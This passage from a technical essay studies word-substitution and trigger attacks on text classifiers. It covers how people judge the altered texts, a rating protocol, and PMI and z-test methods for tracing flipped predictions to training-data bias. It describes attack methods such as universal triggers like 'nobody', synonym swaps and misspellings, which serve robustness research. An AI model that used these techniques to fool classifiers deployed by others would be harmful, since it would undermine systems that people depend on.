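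In one success, the strict attack replaced "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT switched from negative to positive. This is a real error, but a search that finds mostly plurals and verb endings does little to reveal the biases that matter for diagnosis. Strict thresholds help give a conservative estimate of robustness. To find bias, it's better to match the word sense first, keep the thresholds moderate and let people reject the bad replacements.

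### What readers make of the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge film and business reviews that nine attacks had altered. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The next table compares their results for seven of the attacks with those of Mozes and colleagues. All the altered texts had flipped a classifier's prediction.

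| Who or what made the changes | Source of replacements | Label kept, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Label kept, Mozes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | – |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | – |
| PSO | Basic units of meaning | 63.5% | 82% |
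| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 82% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | – |
| Crowd workers | Their own ideas | – | 58% |

With two labels, 55.4% is close to chance, so the flips from BAE and CLARE are poor evidence without a human check. The percentages in the right-hand column are probably higher because Mozes and colleagues averaged about 3.5 ratings per text and left out texts whose average was exactly in the middle. They also used only IMDB reviews, which tend to be long, so other sentences can make the sentiment clear.

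The crowd workers did worse than the programs at preserving sentiment. They could see the classifier's confidence after every change, and by default the interface also highlighted the words that influenced it most. This feedback probably drew them to the words that expressed the sentiment. Their texts read about as naturally as the programs', so checking naturalness would not have exposed the problem.

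The task also affects how many replacements are valid. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human evaluation of an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. In a sample of fact-checking texts, only 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning, and 30% became nonsense. A single wrong word can make a true claim false, even though it might not change the label of a film review.

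Obvious failures still appear in recent comparisons of attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new attack with existing ones, which in some examples replaced "tears" with "greed" and "mr" with "love". The new attack replaced the same words with "crying" and "mister", but it also replaced "melodrama" with "melodramadic", which isn't a word. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

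*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes using large language models to write the replacements, but people need to rate these like any others. A language model isn't a safe substitute for human raters. In a test described in *YESciEval* (2025), Llama 8B gave overly favourable scores to scientific answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Larger models may do better, but anyone who uses one to screen replacements should first compare its ratings with people's on the same task.

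### Judging the published word pairs

Yuan and colleagues avoided attacks that use masked language models because the words these models suggest may not be synonyms. They instead took replacements with the same part of speech from WordNet, but these may not match the sense of the original word either. The verdicts in the next table are editorial judgements of their published examples, not ratings by readers.

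| Replacement | Meaning | Correct label | Grammar and plausibility | Could it support a finding of bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average → mediocre, positive reviews | More critical | Usually survives | Good | Not alone, because "mediocre" is a fair sign of criticism |
| brilliant → brainy, positive reviews | Narrower; wrong for a "brilliant" sunset | Usually survives | Often odd | Only where "brilliant" means intelligent |
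| glorious → splendiferous, positive reviews | Close | Survives | Grammatical but comical | No, unless the classifier knows the word |
| President → Chairman, before "Bush" | False | Survives | Grammatical but implausible | Weakly, because "chairman" is a fair sign of business news |
| cut → contract, before a budget | Close in one rare use | Probably survives | Awkward | No; "reduce" would be a better test |

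In a story about a Senate vote on NASA's funding, replacing "cut" with "contract" produced a decision to "contract the space agency's budget", and this single change made all 63 classifiers mislabel the story. A reader may well be confused too, and think of a commercial contract.

A better candidate from the same list is toilet → bathroom in negative reviews. Neither word expresses an opinion of the film, and "toilet humor" and "bathroom humor" mean the same thing. The rule would have to exclude phrases such as "down the toilet". If it still flips predictions, the two words are worth looking up in the training data.

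### A rating protocol

No standard protocol exists for vetting replacement rules. The one below combines good practice from these studies, and its numbers are recommendations.

1. **Choose the texts.** For each rule, take 50 flipped texts, or all of them if there are fewer. Add some texts in which the rule applied without causing a flip, so that raters can't assume every text is a problem case.
2. **Hide the model's output.** Raters should not see predictions, confidence scores or highlighted words, and they should not have helped to write the rule.
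3. **Label the versions separately.** Five raters label the original and five others label the altered text, with "unclear" as an option. Nobody sees both versions at this stage. The same raters also mark whether the text sounds like something a person might write.
4. **Compare the versions.** Three new raters see both texts side by side. They rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserves the meaning, and say whether it introduces a grammatical error.
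5. **Include controls.** Some pairs should be identical, as in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), and some should contain an obvious reversal. Raters who miss these aren't reading carefully.
6. **Accept or reject each text.** Accept it if at least four of five raters give each version the original label, the average meaning rating is at least 4, and most raters find the grammar and wording acceptable.
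7. **Accept or reject each rule.** Accept the rule if at least 90% of its flipped texts pass. Otherwise, narrow it to the contexts where it works and rate a new sample.

Step 3 uses five raters because individuals make mistakes even on unaltered texts. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of these. If the disagreements were independent, a majority of three raters would be wrong on 3.5% of texts and a majority of five on 1.2%. The real figures are higher because some reviews confuse everyone. For the same reason, the original text needs its own ratings. If readers don't agree on its label, it isn't evidence that the classifier made an error.

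The average meaning rating in step 6 can hide a serious objection. For example, ratings of 5, 5 and 2 average 4, even though one rater thought the meaning had changed. Someone should read these cases, since the dissenting rater may have noticed a second sense of the word.

Measuring acceptance per rule is useful even when acceptance per text is known. Suppose a rule applies to 400 texts and flips 40 of them, and the raters accept 32 of the 40. Counting only valid flips lowers the flip rate from 10% to 8%. The 32 texts are still errors, but the rule is too broad, because a fifth of its flips may be correct predictions. The experts rejected more than half the rules for questions about photographs, which showed that an automatic filter can't determine in advance whether a rule is acceptable.

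Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 18 of 20 flipped texts pass, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If 45 of 50 pass, the range is 79% to 96%. A rule based on only five or six flips should stay provisional even if all of them pass.

### Words that differ in strength

Many replacements keep the label but weaken the evidence for it. For instance, a positive review can contain either "average" or "mediocre", but "mediocre" is harsher. A good classifier should assign a lower positive probability when "mediocre" replaces "average", so part of the drop is correct. If the original probability was near the threshold, even a justified drop can flip the predicted label.

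Two labels are too coarse to detect this. Mozes and colleagues asked for sentiment ratings from 1 to 5, and step 3 of a protocol for sentiment rules should use the same scale. The following figures are invented.

| Replacement in a positive review | Readers' average sentiment | Classifier's probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| average → mediocre | 3.9 → 3.3 | 0.70 → 0.45 |
| film → movie | 3.9 → 3.9 | 0.70 → 0.45 |

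Readers still rate both reviews as positive, but both predictions flip. For "movie", readers saw no difference, so the whole fall of 0.25 is unjustified. For "mediocre", some of the fall is justified, but we can't convert 0.6 points on the readers' scale exactly into a probability. That flip should therefore go into a separate category of errors that don't count towards a finding of bias.

Sometimes a difference in strength between two words can't explain the change in the classifier's output, because it should have the opposite effect. For example, replacing "good" with "excellent" in a positive review should make the classifier more confident that the review is positive. If it becomes less confident, the replacement rule is stronger evidence of bias or a shortcut than a rule that swaps two equally strong words.

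A replacement can also swap opinion words of equal strength. Yuan and colleagues' rule excellent → splendid applies to negative reviews, where either word might praise one actor in a bad film. If readers rate both versions the same but the classifier reacts much more strongly to "splendid", the words' shared positive meaning doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' rule excruciating → harrowing is less suitable, because a critic may call a good war film harrowing but would rarely call it excruciating.

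## Tracing a rule back to the training data

Suppose readers have accepted the rule film → movie, and applying it repeatedly changes correct positive predictions to negative ones. If the classifier learned this from its training data, the training reviews that contain "film" should be positive more often than those that contain "movie". Anyone who has the data can check this by counting labels, but raw counts can mislead because a rare word often occurs with only one label by chance.

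### Measuring an association

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures the strength of the association between a word w and a label y:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y))] = log₂ [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is the share of texts that contain w and have label y, and p(y | w) is the label's share among the texts that contain w. A PMI of 0 means the label is as common among texts containing the word as in the whole dataset, and a PMI of 1 bit means it is twice as common. With two equally common labels, 1 bit is the maximum, because a share of 50% can at most double.

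PMI takes no account of how many texts contain the word. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict ranking by PMI would put words that occur only once at the top. They use a z-test instead, which compares the observed share of a label with the share expected if there were no association:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the expected share (1/2 for two balanced labels, 1/3 for SNLI). The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p̂, and it shrinks as n grows.

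The two measures can rank words in opposite orders, as this invented example from a balanced dataset of positive and negative reviews shows.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing it | 3 | 300 |
| Positive reviews among them | 3 (100%) | 180 (60%) |
| PMI with the positive label | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit | log₂(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits |
| z | 0.5/0.289 ≈ 1.7 | 0.1/0.0289 ≈ 3.5 |

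The rare word has the highest possible PMI, but three positive reviews out of three would occur by chance one time in eight, even with no association. A z of 1.7 overstates the evidence, since it corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The formula relies on an approximation that holds only for large n, so for small counts it's better to calculate the binomial probability directly. A share as high as the common word's would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

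Gardner and colleagues count every occurrence of a word separately, which makes little difference in SNLI's short sentences. For long reviews, it is safer to count each review once, because a review that uses "film" eight times would otherwise have its label counted eight times. If the rule applies only in certain contexts, such as "toilet" before "humor", the count should cover only those contexts.

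A replacement rule involves two words, so the most useful test compares them directly:

z = (p̂_w − p̂_v) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_w + 1/n_v))

where p̄ is the label's share for both words together, leaving out texts that contain both. Suppose "film" occurs in 300 reviews, 56% of them positive, and "movie" in 300 others, 45% of them positive. Tested separately against 50%, the words have z-scores of only 2.1 and −1.7. The difference between them has a z-score of 2.7. A rule can therefore have a traceable source even when neither word looks remarkable in a list of artefacts.

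### Rare words and thousands of tests

*Smoothing* adds a constant to every word-label count before calculating the PMI, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count in SNLI, while Singla and colleagues added 10. The constant determines which of the two words in the example ranks higher.

| Added to each count | PMI of the rare word | PMI of the common word |
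|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Adding 100 to each count suits a dataset with half a million sentence pairs. In a small dataset it would hide real patterns, since even a word that appears in twenty reviews, all positive, would get only 0.13 bits.

Testing all of SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words at a significance level of 1% would make about 280 of them seem associated with a given label by chance alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the required z-score to about 5.0, which the common word in the example would not reach.

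Someone who starts from flips and traces ten rules has only twenty words to test, so a z-score of about 3.3 is enough. But the classifier learned from the same texts in which the words are counted, so the attack tends to find words that happened to appear more often with one label in those texts. Counting the words in new texts from the same source, such as a validation set, avoids this problem. A chance association can still cause a flip, because the classifier cannot distinguish it from a real one, but it is not evidence that people wrote or collected the data in a biased way.

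Very common words need only tiny differences to pass the test. A word that occurs in 30,000 reviews, 51.5% of them positive, has a z-score of 5.2 but a PMI of only 0.04 bits. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words affect a trained model. They gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, single words from SNLI as a premise with an empty hypothesis, or the other way round. On average, words with high z-scores raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction, compared with words with low z-scores. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, another inference dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The words evidently have some effect, but a single word paired with an empty sentence is far from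 a normal input, so the effect in a full sentence could be smaller.

### Inserted words that match the counts

The clearest match between errors and word counts comes from inserting words rather than replacing them. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for single words that change a model's predictions when placed before any SNLI hypothesis. Their program starts with "the" and uses gradients, as *HotFlip* does, to find the word that pushes a whole batch of examples furthest towards a chosen wrong label. They used two models for the search and a third only for testing.

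Putting "nobody" in front of the hypotheses lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15% for the two models used in the search, and from 91% to 0.5% for the third. One of the models then labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Championship" lowered that model's accuracy just as much, but made it predict neutral 98.4% of the time. Each word therefore pushes the model towards a particular label rather than merely confusing it.

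Wallace and colleagues then ranked every word in the SNLI hypotheses by its PMI with each label, adding 100 to the counts. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. The table shows where the ten triggers for each target label stood in that ranking.

| Label the triggers aim for | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Exceptions, with their percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | none |
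| Neutral | 8 of 10 | underpaid (75), adoptive (27) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | calories (85), abilities (69), exert (60), environments (31), conspicuous (22) |

Five of the seven exceptions are triggers for entailment, where the attack mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise, and a fixed word can't increase that overlap for every pair. If they're right, most of the words that match PMI poorly are also weak triggers. The exceptions may also be rare words, whose PMI after smoothing is so close to zero that their percentile is not very informative.

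They also ran the test in reverse, choosing words with a very high PMI for contradiction and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses. One model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is stronger evidence that the rule came from the training data than the result for "no", because readers won't take a stray "tv" for a negation.

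The triggers had high PMI, and high-PMI words worked as triggers. Together, these findings support the claim that these models learned word-label associations from SNLI. If we had only the first finding, the classifier might be responding to some other property that the triggers share, and if we had only the second, high-PMI words might explain few of the errors that a search finds.

The match was much weaker for SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers questions about a paragraph by selecting text from it. Wallace and colleagues inserted phrases containing a false answer and counted how often the model selected it. They compared triggers from their search with triggers made of words that often appear next to real answers to the same kind of question.

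| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words (best of 20) | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

"Because" has the highest PMI of all words before answers to "why" questions, but high-PMI words alone hardly helped the attack. The models seem to look for an answer of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% of the time for "why" and 100% for the other question words. A search for triggers can therefore expose a shortcut that counting single words would not explain.

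### The PMI values behind the transferable rules

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Yuan and colleagues use PMI to explain the rules they derived from an ensemble of models. They list ten rules from MR, the film-review dataset, with each word's PMI for both labels. Because the values differ greatly between a word and its synonym, they conclude that the training data is biased.

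However, the PMI values in the table can't be correct as printed. The value 6.478 occurs eleven times, but the paper defines PMI as a ratio, without a logarithm, and that ratio is at most 2 in a dataset with equally many positive and negative reviews, such as MR. With a logarithm, the maximum would be 1 bit.

The error in the table seems to be a constant of 5.478 added to ordinary PMI in bits. The word "bizarre" has a value of 5.478 for both labels, so it presumably occurs equally often with each, and its PMI should be 0. A word that occurs with only one label should be 1 bit higher, at 6.478, which is exactly the highest value in the table. The value 0.000, which would normally mean no association, seems to stand for words that never occur with that label.

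On this reading, a value of v corresponds to a label share of 2^(v − 6.478), so the two shares for a word should add up to 100%. They do for "excellent" (72% positive and 28% negative), "brilliant", "mediocre", "flaw", "harrowing" and "routine", which makes the reading fairly likely to be right. They don't for "average", whose shares are 60% and 36%. The values 6.408 and 6.478 are also swapped in the row for "flaws", since the printed differences are correct only if they are switched back.

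The next table converts the values into shares.

| Rule | Applied to | Positive share of the original word | Positive share of the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| flaws → flaw | positive reviews | 100% | 5% |
| average → mediocre | positive reviews | 60% or 64% | 5% |
| glorious → splendiferous | positive reviews | 100% | never occurs |
| web → network | positive reviews | 100% | 0% |
| brilliant → brainy | positive reviews | 81% | 0% |
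| toilet → bathroom | negative reviews | 0% | 100% |
| excellent → splendid | negative reviews | 72% | 100% |
| bizarre → outlandish | negative reviews | 50% | 100% |
| excruciating → harrowing | negative reviews | 0% | 86% |
| routine → everyday | negative reviews | 5% | 100% |

Nine of the rules replace a word with one that occurs more often with the wrong label, as we would expect if the rules stem from the training data. The rule that inserts "splendiferous" is different because that word does not appear in the MR training data. It replaces a word of praise with an unknown one, so it reveals a gap in the data rather than an association with negative reviews.

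The table doesn't show how often the words occur, and eleven of the twenty occur with only one label. For such a word, z equals √n, so it needs at least 11 occurrences to pass the test for twenty words. If "toilet" and "bathroom" each occur three times, they are too rare to pass, like the rare word in the first example. If "web" and "network" each occur once, they have opposite labels half the time by chance. Among thousands of synonym pairs, many would have opposite labels even in a dataset with no bias.

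For the other words, we can partly infer the counts from the shares. The simplest fraction that fits "mediocre" is 20 negative reviews out of 21, which gives a z-score of 4.1. For "brilliant" it is 25 positive reviews out of 31, with a z-score of 3.4, and for "harrowing" only 6 out of 7. The true counts could be multiples of these, but the pattern fits poorly with Yuan and colleagues' conclusion, because the best-supported associations mostly belong to words that express an opinion, which are naturally associated with the label. The counts are missing for neutral pairs such as toilet → bathroom, where an association would be a spurious correlation. Recounting these words in MR would quickly settle the matter.

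### Rules built from word counts alone

Yuan and colleagues also tried to derive replacement rules without running any model. They scored each rule with the same kind of sum as in HAWR, their ensemble method, but used PMI in place of the models' outputs:

h(y, w → v) = [PMI(w, y) − PMI(v, y)] + Σ [PMI(v, y′) − PMI(w, y′)], summed over all other labels y′

A replacement scores highly if the old word is typical of the correct label and the new word is typical of other labels. The programs could again change up to 30% of the words.

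| Dataset and models attacked | PMI rules | HAWR |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 39.6% | 69.0% |
| AG News, LSTMs | 45.1% | 75.9% |
| AG News, BERT family | 19.7% | 33.0% |
| MR, all 63 models | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| MR, LSTMs | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| MR, BERT family | 45.1% | 58.3% |

The PMI rules, which need only a table of word counts, fooled the models on 79.0% of film reviews, nine tenths of HAWR's success rate. On AG News, their success rate was less than six tenths of HAWR's. Word counts seem to explain more of the models' weaknesses in short film reviews than in news items. Both the PMI rules and HAWR fooled the BERT models less often than the others.

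Yuan and colleagues attribute HAWR's advantage to the models' outputs, which also reflect how networks work and the contexts in which the words appear. The way the PMI rules are scored may be another reason. If they used the values in the table above, toilet → bathroom would score 12.96 and average → mediocre only 5.06, however rare "toilet" and "bathroom" are. Any pair of words that each occurred once, with opposite labels, would rank at the top. Smoothing might therefore have made the PMI rules more successful, so the figures of 39.6% and 79.0% may understate what word counts can explain.

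In another respect, the figures overstate the role of PMI. Some flips would occur with any synonyms, because replacing up to 30% of the words damages a text. Without a baseline of random replacements from the same synonym list, we can't say how much of the 79.0% depends on PMI. A successful PMI rule also doesn't have to involve a spurious correlation, since a word such as "mediocre" is a legitimate sign of criticism.

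### Importance scores are not counts

An attack can also use what the classifier has learned about words and labels. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, based on TOKI, a tool that checks whether a prediction rests on words related to the predicted label. TOKI takes training texts that the classifier labels correctly and uses an explanation method such as LIME to score each word's importance. It then averages these scores for each word and label. The paper calls this average the word's "correlation" with the label.

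TOKI then groups similar words and marks a group as keywords if its meaning is close to the label's name. The attack replaces a keyword with a similar keyword of low importance, which weakens the evidence for the correct label. It replaces any other word with a similar non-keyword that has high importance for a different label, which strengthens the evidence for a wrong one.

Tung and colleagues compared this attack with A2T, an established attack that takes its synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors. The new attack succeeded more often on ten of eleven datasets and tied on the other. Its success rate on Amazon reviews was 36.2%, compared with 18.7% for A2T. The rates were 80.0% and 65.0% on IMDB, and 19.2% and 15.1% on AG News. The new attack also changed slightly fewer words, for example 7.5 per IMDB review instead of 9.8.

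The improvement suggests that knowing which words a classifier links to which labels makes flips easier to find. However, the gain can't all be credited to the importance scores, because the two attacks also use different synonym lists, and earlier comparisons found that the list alone can change success rates a great deal.

Importance scores are circular as evidence about the dataset because they describe the trained classifier, and a flipped prediction already shows that the classifier treats the two words differently. In one published example, replacing "banal" with "insipid" changed the prediction for a review from negative to positive. Both words are criticisms, so this is a promising case to trace. A low importance score for "insipid" would only confirm that difference. Counting the word's occurrences in the training reviews could show whether it was rare or appeared mostly in favourable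 ones.

Importance scores and label counts are most informative together. A word that has a high score and appears mostly under one label is a good candidate for a shortcut. If the score is high but the word appears about equally under each label, the score is more likely to come from pretraining or a combination of words. If the word appears mostly under one label but its score is low, the classifier may be ignoring the correlation.

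### Is every correlation an artefact?

Even a well-measured association might be a legitimate part of the task, but Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that every single-word correlation in language understanding is spurious. They argue that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so a classifier that gains from relying on one word has learned how people tend to write, which they call "extra-linguistic" information. They define a *competency problem* as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. They count any detectable deviation from this as an artefact, so their test uses a p₀ of 1/2 or 1/3.

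This definition gives a clear test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about individual words. It suits natural language inference well, because words like "cat" or "sleeping" shouldn't predict the relation between two sentences on their own. But nearly every word fails the test if the dataset is large enough. Making the dataset ten times larger roughly triples the z-score of the same small skew, so the list of artefacts grows even though the data hasn't got worse.

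Gardner and colleagues also allow an exception. They examined whether a phrase such as "with meatballs" belongs to the verb or the noun in sentences like "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, and they don't count this as an artefact because grammar practically determines the answer. A strong correlation with a simple feature can therefore be legitimate, and someone has to decide which correlations are. Wallace and colleagues made such a decision when they barred sentiment words from their film-review triggers, so that the search wouldn't return words like "amazing" for negative reviews.

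Eisenstein replies that such correlations are not all alike and distinguishes two properties that the strict view treats as one. A feature is informative if some labels are more common than others when it is present. *Counterfactual invariance* holds if changing the feature would not change the correct label. "Amazing" is informative, but replacing it with "dreadful" can change the correct label. If "film" is informative in a set of reviews, replacing it with "movie" still doesn't change the correct label. Eisenstein considers cases like "film" especially troubling, because correlations without a causal basis often don't hold in texts from other sources.

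*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes features that affect the label but don't determine it. For example, adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a good classifier must react to the word without predicting contradiction whenever it occurs. For such features, neither a balanced count across labels nor an unchanged prediction is the right goal. The paper argues that these features are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones.

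Diagnosing a replacement rule already covers both halves of Eisenstein's distinction. The readers who vet the rule establish that the replacement leaves the correct label unchanged, and the count shows whether the words are informative. Comparing the two words with each other also avoids the dispute about p₀, because the comparison doesn't require "excellent" to occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. If readers find "excellent" and "splendid" interchangeable in the texts where the rule applies, a large difference between their label shares needs an explanation.

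The rule may reflect a pattern that also holds outside the dataset. Perhaps critics who write "film" really do like more of what they review, in which case the dataset represents reviews accurately and the classifier has learned a true but irrelevant pattern. Checking for the same correlation in texts from another source helps to show whether this is so. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions, which suggests that the correlation comes from how people wrote the crowdsourced examples. If "film" also marked praise in several unrelated collections of reviews, the correlation would reflect how reviewers write in general.

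### When the training data is closed

These counts require access to the training data. Singla and colleagues tried to find triggers without it. Their program, MINIMAL, starts each artificial text as "the the the" and replaces the words until the model's probability for one label is as high as possible. It then searches for triggers on these texts instead of real ones. For SNLI it found "nobody", as a search on real data had. The method needs the model's word vectors and gradients, so it isn't suitable for a service that returns only answers.

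Because SNLI is public, Singla and colleagues could look up the words in the artificial texts. Some had a very high PMI, such as "naked" and "sleeping" for contradiction, but the average was only around the 70th percentile for each label, where randomly chosen words would average about the 50th. Many of the words that a model seems to link to a label evidently have no strong association with it in the data, and with a closed dataset nobody could tell which words these are. The percentiles therefore suggest a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that one can mine either the model or the dataset for the same information.

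Most developers of large language models don't publish their training data, and publishing it would only partly solve the problem. PMI and the z-test need labelled examples, and most of the training text has no labels for the task. A flip may come from this general text, from later training on people's preferences, or from a copy of a public review dataset, and it looks the same in each case.

When a model's training data is private, a vetted rule can show only that the model's answer, on the tested texts and with the prompt used, depends on a choice between words that readers consider equivalent. Word counts from a public collection of similar texts can make an explanation for this more plausible. For instance, if "insipid" is rare in every public set of reviews, it was probably rare in the private training data too. But a skew in public data isn't evidence of the same skew in private data,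 especially if it comes from instructions given to one group of annotators.

Conclusions can be firmer when part of the training data is public. Many classifiers are pretrained on closed data but fine-tuned on a public dataset, where we can count how often each word appears with each label. If the original word and its replacement have very different label shares in that dataset, it is the most likely source of the flip. If their label shares are the same across hundreds of examples each, associations between single words and labels in that dataset can't explain the flip, and the next places to look are pretraining and combinations of words.

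## Ruling out other causes and confirming the shortcut

Label counts that match the flips don't prove that a word's association with a label caused them. Suppose "film" occurs mostly in positive training reviews and "movie" in negative ones, and replacing "film" with "movie" turns positive predictions negative. The classifier may have learned the association. But the flips may instead come from some other property of the new word, or from the replacement itself, in which case the skew in the data is a coincidence.

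| Other explanation | What we would expect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The new word is rare or never occurred in training | Other rare words cause flips too, whatever their labels | Try equally rare words that have no skew |
| The classifier splits the new word into unusual pieces | Other words with as many pieces cause flips too | Try words with the same number of pieces |
| The text was already near the decision boundary | Almost any replacement flips it | Measure the change in score on every text, not just the flips |
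| One training run happened to turn out that way | The effect disappears in other runs | Retrain from different random starts |
| The search tried thousands of words and kept the best | The effect shrinks on new texts | Retest on texts that the search did not use |

### Rare words and the "unknown" token

Synonym attacks mostly replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) ran four attacks on a RoBERTa classifier for IMDB reviews, which had an accuracy of 93.4% before the attacks. It compared how often the old and new words occurred in the classifier's training data, using the natural logarithm of the counts, so a difference of 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other.

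| Attack | Old words, mean log count | New words, mean log count | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

PWWS typically replaces a word with one about 12 times rarer. But the gap is even larger for randomly chosen synonyms, so it mainly reflects the synonym lists, in which most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

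The two attacks on random words insert words that are almost equally rare. Yet random synonyms lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 6 points, while the most damaging synonyms lowered it by 52. Rarity alone therefore explains little of the damage to RoBERTa. It may matter more for older networks, since random synonyms lowered an LSTM's accuracy on the same reviews from 83.1% to 64.7%.

Mozes and colleagues also restricted replacements to words as common as the original, which made the attacks much weaker. They attribute this to having fewer candidates, but the restriction may also have removed words that worked because they were rare. A fair comparison would give another attack equally few candidates, chosen without regard to frequency.

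Their method for detecting attacks replaces rare words with common ones of similar meaning, and it raised accuracy under PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. The common word is often the one that the attack removed. In one example, the attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the method changed both words back. Because this restores the original text, the recovery doesn't show whether the new words caused the error by being rare or through some other property.

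Word-level classifiers usually convert every word outside their vocabulary to a single "unknown" token. This token can itself favour one class, although researchers often treat it as neutral, for instance when they replace a word with it to measure that word's influence. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers by misspelling important words so that they became "unknown". They found that 70% of the "unknown" tokens in the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails occurred in spam. A misspelling can therefore make a classifier more likely to label an email as spam, whichever word is misspelled.

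A baseline in the same paper fits this explanation. When Gao and colleagues misspelled up to 30 randomly chosen words per text, an LSTM's accuracy on Enron fell from 96.4% to 67.8%. On seven other datasets, the LSTM lost at most about a tenth of its original accuracy. The share of words misspelled doesn't explain the difference. Thirty words make up 16% of an average Enron email and about three quarters of an average AG News item, yet accuracy on AG News fell by just over one point.

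The 70% figure needs a baseline too, because if spam contained 70% of all the words in the collection, "unknown" wouldn't be skewed at all. Gao and colleagues don't report spam's share of the words, but they found the space character was less skewed than "unknown". Since the number of spaces roughly follows the number of words, the skew of "unknown" is probably real.

A correlation between the "unknown" token and a label is still dataset bias, but it concerns rare words as a group. Counting labels for the replacement word would miss it, because a word outside the vocabulary may have few training examples or none, so the count should cover the "unknown" token instead. BERT and similar models split most unfamiliar words into pieces, so for them it makes sense to count the pieces as well.

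### Borderline texts and lucky training runs

A word replacement with a small effect can flip the prediction if the text is already near the decision boundary, so a diagnostic test should average the change in score over every text to which the rule applies. For a label with probability p, the score can be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which allow a fair comparison between confident and borderline texts, as logits do in HAWR.

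A classifier can be highly confident in the wrong label even if the original text was a borderline case. Gao and colleagues found that the LSTM gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the altered Enron emails that fooled it. But each email could contain up to 30 misspellings, so many small effects could have added up. The classifier's probability before a single replacement is more informative.

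Chance differences between training runs can be large even when the data and design are the same. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI three times, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs averaged 84.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. They also tested the models on HANS, which includes pairs in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. But on one group of such pairs, accuracy averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the runs evidently differed in how much they relied on word overlap. Training a model the size of BERT three to five times is usually practical and will reveal the least stable flips.

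### Control replacements

A *control replacement* matches the suspected one in everything except its association with a label. It should have the same part of speech, a similar frequency and the same number of subword pieces, and sound equally natural to readers. The program applies both replacements to the same texts and compares the changes in score.

An exact match rarely exists, partly because a replacement both removes the old word and adds the new one. Two controls can separate these effects. The figures below are invented and cover 200 positive reviews that contain both "film" and "maybe".

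| Replacement | Positive share of old and new word in training | Mean change in log-odds of positive | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | 56% → 45% | −0.60 | 14 |
| film → picture | 56% → 50% | −0.25 | 6 |
| maybe → perhaps | 50% → 50% | −0.05 | 1 |

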